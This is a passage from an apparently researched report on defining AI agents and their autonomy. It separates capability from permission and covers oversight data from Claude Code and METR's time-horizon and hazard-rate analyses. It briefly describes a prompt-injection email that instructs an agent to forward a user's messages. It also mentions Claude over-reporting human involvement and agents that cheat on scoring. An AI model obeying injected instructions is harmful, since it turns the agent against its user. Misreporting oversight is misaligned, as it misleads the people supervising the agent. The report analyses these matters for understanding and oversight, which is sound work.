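Learning is a separate dimension here, so autonomy no longer includes what Russell and Norvig meant by the term, which makes the concept clearer. But Lassiter and Bent's survey also shows that researchers still measure the rest of autonomy in incompatible ways. Some rate the tasks a system can perform, and others rate the role of the system or its user. One scale, from Morris and colleagues, reserves the word "agent" for its top level, fully autonomous AI. Lassiter and Bent note that most AI agents would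 not qualify.

### What companies, lawmakers and standards bodies write

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* has the shortest current definition: "Agents are systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf." It excludes simple chatbots because their models don't control how a sequence of steps unfolds. *Building agents*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, defines an agent as a system with instructions, guardrails and access to tools. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* describes an agent as a system that can "plan, decide, and act independently" within guardrails set by humans. This last definition doesn't specify how much a person can intervene before the system is no longer independent.

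Anthropic published two different definitions of an agent within two months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) defines an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". Anthropic's April 2026 essay on trustworthy agents limits the term to a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" during a task instead of following a fixed script. The February definition is wider, since it also covers a fixed workflow in which the model fills in one tool call. The researchers chose it because they could check whether a model had a tool, but not whether it was directing its own process. They were studying nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers and mostly couldn't see how those calls fitted together into longer runs.

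The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines AI systems rather than agents. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", together with an ability to operate without human intervention. "Some degree" is a very low bar, which chatbots and even systems that only score loan applications easily meet. That is reasonable for the Act's purpose, because the definition only determines which systems the law is about, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular system acts alone.

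At the other extreme, ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, calls a system autonomous only if it can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that carries out its whole mission without help has only "full automation". The standard defines an AI agent separately, as an automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals. An agent can therefore work all night unsupervised and still not be autonomous in the standard's sense, if it can only pursue the goal it was given.

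### Five questions

"Without human input" can be an answer to at least five questions, and most of the disagreement comes from authors answering different ones.

A user's request, a clock, or an alarm from a monitoring system can start an agent's task. Starting without a person is often trivial, since even an alarm clock can do it. Wooldridge and Jennings mean something more ambitious when they require agents to take the initiative.

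A person usually sets an agent's goal but may leave a lot out. "Move my appointment to Thursday at three" specifies almost everything, while "sort out my week" leaves the model to decide what a sorted week would be. The goal can also come from the wrong person. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material that the agent reads, such as an email with instructions to forward the user's last ten messages. An agent that obeys is acting on human input, but the input comes from the attacker rather than its user.

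Agents choose their own steps, whereas workflows follow steps a programmer fixed. Anthropic's April definition also concerns who chooses the steps, as does Russell and Norvig's clock example, in a different form.

**Who approves the steps?** A person may approve each action, a whole plan, or nothing. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the model proposes a plan and chooses most of its steps, and the user can edit and approve it before anything happens. A person chose every step of the payroll program long ago, but nobody approves its monthly run.

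**Who can notice and stop them?** Stopping an agent's actions takes someone who can see what the system is doing, understands it, and can intervene in time. Approving and stopping are both forms of oversight, but one can fall while the other rises, so counting only approvals can make it look as if users are ceasing to supervise. In Anthropic's February study, people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work between one stop and the next. Anthropic thinks the experienced users had switched from checking each action to watching and stepping in, but acknowledges that they may also have been giving it harder tasks.

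Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The scale distinguishes a human "in the loop", whose approval the system needs, from a human "on the loop", who can step in to stop it. It covers approval and intervention well, but it doesn't cover where the task and the goal came from.

### Governing oneself

In philosophy, autonomy often means governing oneself by one's own reasons. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and Immanuel Kant used it for a will that gives itself the law it follows. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a related modern view, which they trace to Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor, that autonomy depends on the ability to take a position on one's own desires. A dog eats when it is hungry, but a person can also ask why they eat under stress, disapprove of it, and adopt a policy of eating differently.

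All five questions concern a system's relation to the people around it, whereas self-government concerns a being's relation to its own motives. An employee whose manager checks every letter can still be self-governing, because they can live by reasons of their own. Conversely, Frankfurt describes an addict who takes a drug while wishing not to want it. Even if nobody supervises the addict or has the power to stop them, they aren't governing themselves in this sense.

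A machine can also act without human approval and still not govern itself. A computer virus that has spread beyond its author's reach runs without approval, and perhaps nobody can stop it, but it has no view about whether it ought to spread. Even the ability to change one's own goal, which ISO/IEC 22989 requires for autonomy, is not enough for self-government. A program that replaced its goal every hour with one drawn at random from a list would be modifying its goal without supervision, but it would have no reason for any of the changes.

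Evidence that an agent worked for hours without help doesn't show that it is self-governing. It could have done so whether or not machines have reasons for what they do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly set such questions aside, pointing out that a robot can cross a room and do complex things there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

The word "agency" causes similar confusion. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, from autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper uses "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action. An agent that can only use a calculator but does sums in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for advice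 has more agency and less autonomy.

### Five systems compared

The five questions give quite different profiles for systems that people casually call automatic or autonomous.

| System | Start | Goal | Steps | Approval | Notice and stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A change in temperature | The householder | The designer's two rules | Nobody | Anyone in the room |
| Payroll script that runs on the 25th | The clock | The employer | The programmer | Nobody | Often nobody until the money has moved |
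| Ordinary chatbot without tools | The user, with each message | The user | The model chooses words but takes no actions | The reader, for whatever follows | The user |
| Coding agent working for an hour | The user | The user, in outline | The model | The user or nobody, depending on settings | The user, if watching |
| Agent instructed by another AI | The other AI | The other AI, from a person's broader request | The model | The other AI or nobody | A person, if they can see into that run |

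A coding agent is more autonomous than a payroll script because it chooses its own steps, even though the script runs with less human involvement. The script starts without anyone, needs no approval, and may finish before anybody looks, while the agent waits for a request and may stop to ask questions. But the script does exactly what a programmer foresaw, whereas the agent might rewrite a file that the user had forgotten existed. A thermostat also acts without anyone approving its steps, but it has only two possible steps.

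At the start of 2026, an hour was a long run for a coding agent. In Anthropic's February study, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. But Anthropic has also reported that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Longer runs change how approval and stopping work in practice, even if the settings stay the same, because a person can't watch continuously for 11 days.

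The chatbot is almost the reverse of the script. A person fills every column except the one for steps, where the model chooses only words, so OpenAI declines to call it an agent. This also makes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.2 rating less surprising. They gave the chatbot credit for choosing what to write but rated it low because of the other columns.

The agent instructed by another AI is the hardest case of the five. One of OpenAI's examples is a customer service system in which a "triage" agent receives a message about a recent purchase and hands the conversation to an order agent, which has tools to track orders and start refunds. OpenAI calls this a one-way transfer of control. The customer who began the exchange is human, but the company that pays for the refund may have had no person involved. The term "human input" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which human is meant.

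In other designs, a managing agent keeps control and uses the rest as sub-agents. A person might ask it to prepare a product launch, and it might decide to have a second agent email forty customers. Feng and colleagues count the managing agent as the second agent's "user", since by their definition a user can be a human or an AI. The second agent therefore has little autonomy if the managing agent approves its every step, even if no person has seen any of those steps. This is a useful way to describe how the agents relate to each other, but it would mislead as a measure of human control, because adding a supervising AI would make the whole system appear less autonomous without involving a person.

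### Definitions that admit too much or too little

Run against these systems, the definitions miss in both directions.

| Definition | What it mainly turns on | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Whether experience or the designer determines the steps | Any program can be an agent; a tireless system that can't learn has little autonomy |
| Wooldridge and Jennings | No direct intervention; control over its own actions | Read strictly, leaves out an agent that asks before each action |
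| Franklin and Graesser | Acting over time and sensing the results | Admits the thermostat |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Range of tasks and human oversight, on one scale | Partial autonomy for a chatbot; no good place for an unsupervised thermostat |
| OpenAI, shortest definition | Accomplishing tasks independently | Doesn't settle how much approval is compatible with independence |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Having tools | Admits fixed workflows |
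| Anthropic, April 2026 | Who chooses the steps | Nothing about approval or stopping |
| EU AI Act | Some independence from human involvement | Covers most AI systems, with or without tools |
| ISO/IEC 22989, "autonomy" | Whether the system can change its own goal or domain | Excludes the coding agent, however long it works |

An overly broad definition of autonomy does little harm in a textbook, where a thermostat is a useful first example, but it matters more in a rule. A law requiring a human supervisor for every "autonomous system" would be absurd if it covered thermostats, and it would have almost no effect if it covered only systems that rewrite their own goals. Readers will usually notice that a thermostat doesn't belong, but they are less likely to notice when a narrow definition lets a company correctly say that its product isn't autonomous, even though the product changes files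 all night and nobody checks them.

Of these definitions, Anthropic's from April best identifies agents, because it includes the coding agent and excludes the thermostat, the script and the chatbot. It doesn't measure autonomy and wasn't meant to. In a footnote to the February study, Anthropic describes autonomy as an "emergent characteristic of a deployment", which depends on how the model behaves, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed.

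### A working definition

In this report, an agent is a system in which a model chooses and takes successive actions towards a goal, using the results of earlier ones. Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human involvement. A person is involved if they choose or approve the steps, and their approval counts only if they had a real chance to refuse. Approval by another AI doesn't count.

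Whether an agent acted without human input is separate from who started the task, who set the goal and who could have stopped it. Requiring an agent to start its own tasks or set its own goals would exclude nearly all the agents people now use. A person who could have intervened but didn't has not chosen or approved the agent's actions, and those actions are still the agent's own.

On this definition, the thermostat and the payroll script are automatic but not agents, because no model chooses their steps. The chatbot isn't an agent either, since it takes no actions. The coding agent is one, and so is the agent that takes its instructions from another AI. The definition leaves out some systems that are autonomous in an ordinary sense, such as simple controllers that run a refinery by fixed rules. It also makes autonomy depend on how people use a system on a given occasion. If a user approves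 each of a coding agent's actions in the morning and switches the approvals off after lunch, the agent is more autonomous in the afternoon, even though its model and abilities are the same.

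## Being able to act alone and being allowed to

"Autonomous" can mean that an AI agent is able to finish a job without help or that it is allowed to go ahead without asking. The ability is a property of the model and its scaffold, and a tester can measure it before anybody uses the system. Permission is set in each deployment, so two customers can give the same model different amounts of autonomy. A user who switches off a coding agent's approvals, for example, gives it more permission but no new abilities. Skill and permission can also differ in a workplace, where an experienced accountant may need a second signature on every large payment while a trainee left alone in the office may be able to pay anyone.

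Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy depends on how an agent is deployed, so a developer can decide how autonomous it is even when its abilities and environment are fixed. They therefore count their calculator agent, which can do hardly anything, as more autonomous than a well-equipped agent that keeps consulting its user.

### One request, five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues imagine a single agent to show what a developer can vary. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and use a computer it shares with its user. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and request stay the same throughout.

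At Level 1, the user is an operator and does the planning. When they open a search engine, the agent suggests queries. When they read a report, they can press a key for a summary, and when they start on a chart in a code editor, the agent offers to complete the line. It doesn't carry out anything until the user asks for it or accepts a suggestion.

At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user rewrites parts of it. The agent reads and summarises reports, while the user handles the hypotheses and the datasets. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to do without the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can immediately take over its work.

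A Level 3 user is a consultant, who can comment on the work but may be unable to take it over. The agent plans the whole project and submits the plan. If the user would rather see the research questions before any data analysis, they tell the agent, and it writes a new plan. Later, the agent asks which parts of the literature deserve closer reading.

The approver at Level 4 hears from the agent much less. The user specifies beforehand what needs approval, such as any login page. The agent shows its plan without waiting for comments, picks its own datasets, and stops only when it needs something like a password. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual one in bullet points and asks for a yes or no, whereas a Level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

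At Level 5 the user is an observer. The agent turns the request into a finished report, with code and charts, and works around any obstacles. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

| Level | User's role | Control the agent must offer | Example in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, and starts or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot |
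| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent can hand control to each other, and both can see progress | OpenAI's Operator (despite its name) |
| 3 | Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | Devin, a programming agent |
| 5 | Observer | Emergency off-switch | Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft |

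Level 5 is narrower than "fully autonomous" suggests. A coding agent that works for hours with its approvals switched off is still below Level 5 if the user can type in a correction. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions for sealed test environments and for material so complicated that a person would only add mistakes.

### Scoring ability separately

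Feng and colleagues' levels cover only one side of the distinction. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, rates both. Its ability rating combines how well a system does a task (performance) with how many kinds of task it can do (generality). A "competent" general system matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. As of September 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT "emerging", the level below competent.

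The framework rates autonomy separately from performance and generality, so a system can have any rating on those two whatever its autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, praises the framework for making this separation explicit. The autonomy scale runs from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as an agent. These labels describe the AI's role, whereas in Feng and colleagues' levels the "consultant" is the user.

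In Morris and colleagues' account, the two scales are still connected because greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but it doesn't determine which level people choose. They expected AI to work as a consultant once general systems reached the "emerging" level, and as a fully autonomous agent only at the "exceptional" level. In their example, people with a car that can drive itself anywhere might still want to drive it by hand to teach a learner, to hold a driving test, for fun, or in weather that blinds the sensors.

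Unlocking is a forecast of when a level of autonomy will work well, and people can try it sooner. Voyager, for example, dates from 2023, when Morris and colleagues still rated every general system as "emerging". They define a fully autonomous AI, their top autonomy level, as one that acts as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when appropriate. The scale therefore has no obvious place for a system that runs unattended and behaves badly, which is awkward because that is the kind people worry about.

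Morris and colleagues also did not supply a test for assigning the ability levels. They described what a benchmark should contain and left others to build one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls their framework a first step, but says the field still lacks empirical grounding and proposes a framework based on cognitive abilities.

### From a capability score to a permission

A company that wants to deploy an agent next month can't wait for a complete test of general intelligence. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a cruder procedure they developed for ExxonMobil. It gives each system a capability level, C1 to C5, and an allowed level, A1 to A5.

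| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Permission: what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Carry out one small task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason, and help people decide | Recommend, while people carry out everything |
| 3 | Plan and use tools for a task that a person has defined | Act under supervision, with approval, reversible steps or some other safeguard |
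| 4 | Work out and complete an open-ended job from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving the steps |
| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | Make decisions within policies that people set in advance |

Reviewers first judge capability from the whole system's observable behavior. This sets the highest permission level they may grant, so a system at capability level C3 can have permission level A3 at most. They then apply the company's existing risk questionnaire, which covers how much harm the system could do, whether people could reverse its actions, and who would be responsible for them. If the risk is too high, reviewers grant a lower permission level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

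Two of the company's own systems illustrate this. One finds and repairs gaps in live data from drilling sensors. Its component agents are each at C3, but together they can locate a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system at C4. It runs at A3, with a person approving the important steps, because a careless repair can corrupt other data that depends on the same source. The other system helps engineers interpret some 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only advise, at A2, because engineers have no known right answer to check its conclusions against and cannot undo the choice of wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well.

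Having two scores lets the company move the data system down to A2, or back up later, without reassessing what it can do. A single score would have to fall when the company became more cautious, making it look as if the software had got worse.

The cap works less well for simple machines. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may receive greater freedom within a tightly limited scope, but their table limits a C1 system to A1, where it acts only when a person calls it. A payroll script is less capable than anything on the list, yet it pays the whole staff unattended every month. The cap would also keep Feng and colleagues' calculator agent at or near A1, although they count it as highly autonomous.

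The trouble is that the permission scale's levels rise with the breadth of the job, from one local task to a whole organisation, as well as with the absence of a supervisor. The cap is sensible for broad jobs, since a system that can't plan shouldn't be in charge of a refinery, but in a narrow job that never changes, being predictable matters more than being able to plan.

### What users permitted in practice

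Anthropic's February 2026 study is evidence of how much autonomy people actually gave its models. The researchers had Claude rate tool calls from customers' products for risk, autonomy and human involvement. In Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions, they measured how long each turn lasted.

The median turn length barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. It rose steadily and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that ability wasn't the only cause, and that users were also trusting the tool more and giving it more ambitious work. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from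 5.4 to 3.3.

Anthropic infers from all this that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. That may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests. Better models would also explain why staff succeeded more often and intervened less. And a short turn doesn't show that anyone held the model back, because some tasks, such as renaming a variable, take Claude only seconds.

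The rise in automatic approvals as users gain experience is more direct evidence about permission. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so part of the rise may reflect users taking a while to change the setting. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of the customers' tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none.

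The model also contributed to this. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic concludes that pre-release tests can't fully predict how autonomous a model will be in use.

### Running time is not task length

Anthropic also compared its figures with those of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take skilled people nearly five hours. That task length is called the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. By contrast, only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

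The five-hour time horizon is measured in a skilled person's working time and the 42-minute turn in the agent's, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the agent's unused autonomy. Comparing them requires the agent's speed, which neither figure includes. If the agent works ten times as fast as a skilled person, a 42-minute turn covers seven hours of human work, which is more than the time horizon. If it works at human speed, the same turn covers only 42 minutes of human work, about a seventh of the horizon.

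Turn length can also rise for bad reasons. An agent that spends all night repeating a failing command produces a very long turn and no result. METR's tests also have no user who might interrupt and no real consequences, whereas a turn in Claude Code ends whenever the model asks a question. Anthropic acknowledges the two measures aren't directly comparable, but still thinks that together they suggest an overhang.

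Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says, citing METR's result, that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, "could work for" at least 16 hours. This wording is easy to misread, because the 16 hours are again the time that the tasks would take people. The model may have finished in a fraction of that time. The result was near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks.

### Later figures, and a new default

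Anthropic's more recent *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who makes the decisions in Claude Code rather than how long the model runs. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it.

Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The average was about five for people the model judged to be novices at the task and twelve for those it judged to be experts. The difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and the same family of models, so better models alone don't explain it. People who know what they want seem to give instructions that let an agent do more per prompt.

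Other users have stopped giving permission step by step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed. Users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they apparently read the plans and approved commands with little scrutiny.

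In August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier, a separate automatic check, reviews the tool calls and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Anyone can choose a different mode, and a company's administrator can fix one for all its staff.

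Since approval by another AI doesn't count as human involvement, Claude Code became more autonomous that month for users who had been checking commands carefully before approving them and who kept the new default. The change didn't require a better model, and it was smaller than it looked for users who had been approving commands out of habit.

At Anthropic, approving every step an agent takes may no longer be realistic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A manager there could still set every agent to ask first, but the staff would have no time to consider each request. This may be why Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development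 inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish separate figures for how much of the research AI performs and how well people oversee agents' actions.

### How far autonomy is a choice

The new default in Claude Code is about as clear a case as one could want for Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision. Their own method of measuring it fits that view less well. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent attempts a set of tasks with a user on standby. In the first round the user gives no help. If the agent's score falls below a chosen threshold *T*, the user starts giving approvals, then advice, then more, until the agent passes:

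level = the highest level of autonomy at which the agent's score ≥ *T*

An agent that passes Feng and colleagues' test without help counts as Level 5, the highest level, even if its developer built it to consult the user before every action. That agent has low autonomy by their definition, which depends on the developer's design. The results differ because the test measures how much help the agent needs, not how much it must accept. The procedure measures ability well, but to measure permission, an evaluator would have to leave the agent in its normal settings and count how often it stopped to consult the user.

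The lower levels also take skill. A Level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem. If the dentist's practice charges for late changes, an agent that doesn't realise this will move the appointment without asking, even if it has been told to ask before taking costly actions. Morris and colleagues similarly think AI will work well as a collaborator, or in a more independent role, only if it has learned when to ask a human for help. A developer can force an agent to ask about everything or nothing with a few lines of code, but getting it to ask at the right moments depends on the model.

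Even where an agent's autonomy is a choice, several parties share that choice. The company that trains the model influences how readily it stops to ask, the company that builds the product sets the default level of autonomy, an employer may prevent users from changing it, and the user decides whether to read the approval prompts. Feng and colleagues address developers, who control only some of these decisions.

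Ability also limits what an agent can achieve with the permission it has. In the command-line tests described earlier, Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the new text, and wider permission would not have helped. Much stronger models have limits too. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026, in *Our latest work*, that it had tried six models on tasks from its own daily work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of general capability.

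A developer can choose how much an agent does without a person, but not how well the agent does it. Limited ability also doesn't limit the damage an agent can do. ExxonMobil's data system needs considerable skill to repair a gap in the drilling records, but much less to corrupt them by starting the wrong repair job.

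## Whether skill in answering predicts skill in acting

A company choosing an agent often knows little more than how well the underlying model answers questions. That should be some guide to how well the agent will act, because the same model writes both the answers and the tool calls, and a model that can't explain how a database works is unlikely to repair one.

A model that answers well could still act poorly. A person who reads a bad answer can ignore it or ask again, but a scaffold executes a bad tool call, and the agent's next step starts from the result. An agent also often has to find the kind of facts that a question usually supplies. In the dentist example, the model had to read the calendar before it could rule out Friday. An agent also has to notice its own mistakes, since there may be nobody to point them out.

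### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose a task takes *n* steps and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened before. If a single wrong step ruins the task, the chance of success is

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On a hundred separate questions, a model that is right 99% of the time would make about one mistake, and a model that is right 99.9% of the time would probably make none. A tester might reasonably call them equally good. But on a hundred-step task where any mistake causes failure, the first model would fail almost two times in three and the second about one time in ten. Models that seem equally good at answering questions can therefore differ greatly as agents, even if acting only requires using the same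 skill many times.

The formula leaves out repair. If the agent catches and fixes a share *r* of its errors before they do any damage, the chance of success becomes

P(success) = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors succeeds on 90% of hundred-step tasks. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none has the same success rate. A test of single questions gives a model little chance to show that it can repair errors. Repair also depends on the environment. A coding agent can run the program and read the error message, but an agent that emails the wrong client may never find out.

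Some evidence suggests that models have become better at recovering from their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) compares 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 with 32 by a later model. It reports that newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. Agents still struggled in "messier" environments, where they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information.

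The formula also assumes that a step is equally hard wherever it occurs. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and at each step it had to multiply the latest result by one coefficient and add another. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

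Most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, starting from the correct middle value, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. The effect was larger in a second small model, gpt-oss-20b, at lengths of 48 and 96. Neither model used tools, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a working agent. Still, the result is a reason to expect models to do worse on long tasks than their accuracy on short questions would suggest, and to break up long jobs if people can check the intermediate results.

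### Measuring tasks in human time

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can score. METR pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt them under roughly the same conditions as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent six times per task, checks for runs that cheated the scoring, and fits a curve:

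P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the time horizon at 50% success. METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same curve.

An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but not on each one. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelance contractor.

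### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the early METR results. Perhaps an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Survival analysts call this chance the hazard rate. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, *T*₅₀, and

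P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

This is the chained-step formula with minutes in place of steps. It would explain why an agent is less likely to complete two days' work than one. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same for Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of getting through both. Ord took a good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

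The model also fixes how much shorter a task must be for an agent to do it more reliably:

*T*₈₀ / *T*₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

The measured ratios of 80% to 50% horizons are lower than the ratio of about a third that a constant hazard implies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's 80% figure for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, which makes the ratio 0.18. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. In all these cases, agents are less reliable on fairly short tasks than Ord's model implies.

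Ord accepted this in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve. This has one more parameter, *k*:

P(success) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6, all significantly below 1. The human estimate was 0.37, so people with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

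With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is closer to GPT-5's 0.18 than Ord's original 0.32. The choice of curve matters far more at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, and the Weibull curve gives about 16 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", which is a problem because much useful work needs at least that reliability.

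Zhao shows that the falling hazard doesn't establish that agents improve during a task or learn to repair their errors, because a mix of hard and easy tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 2% of the hard ones and 93% of the easy ones, or 47% overall. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds at almost none of the hard ones and 87% of the easy ones, or 44% overall. The hazard appears much higher in the first hour than in the second, though it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and GPT-5's split between tasks it always solves and tasks it always fails suggests that differences between tasks are large.

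Zhao proves that any METR curve with *β* no greater than 1 could come from constant hazards that differ between tasks, and that the hazard could even be rising within each task. Repeated runs of one task are more informative because they share its difficulty. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard and, for some of the strongest models, signs of a rising one. But that analysis assumes that the opening of a long task is no harder than the same work set as a short task, which was not true in the arithmetic experiments. To find out whether agents recover as they go, testers would have to record whether each run is still correct at fixed points.

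### The latest horizons

The 50% horizon has grown quickly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) reported that it had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours by March 2026.

The confidence interval on that figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly everything in METR's task suite, which left few tasks hard enough to show the limit of its ability. METR (2026) had also measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest were guesses. METR eventually warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

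On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites a report in The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

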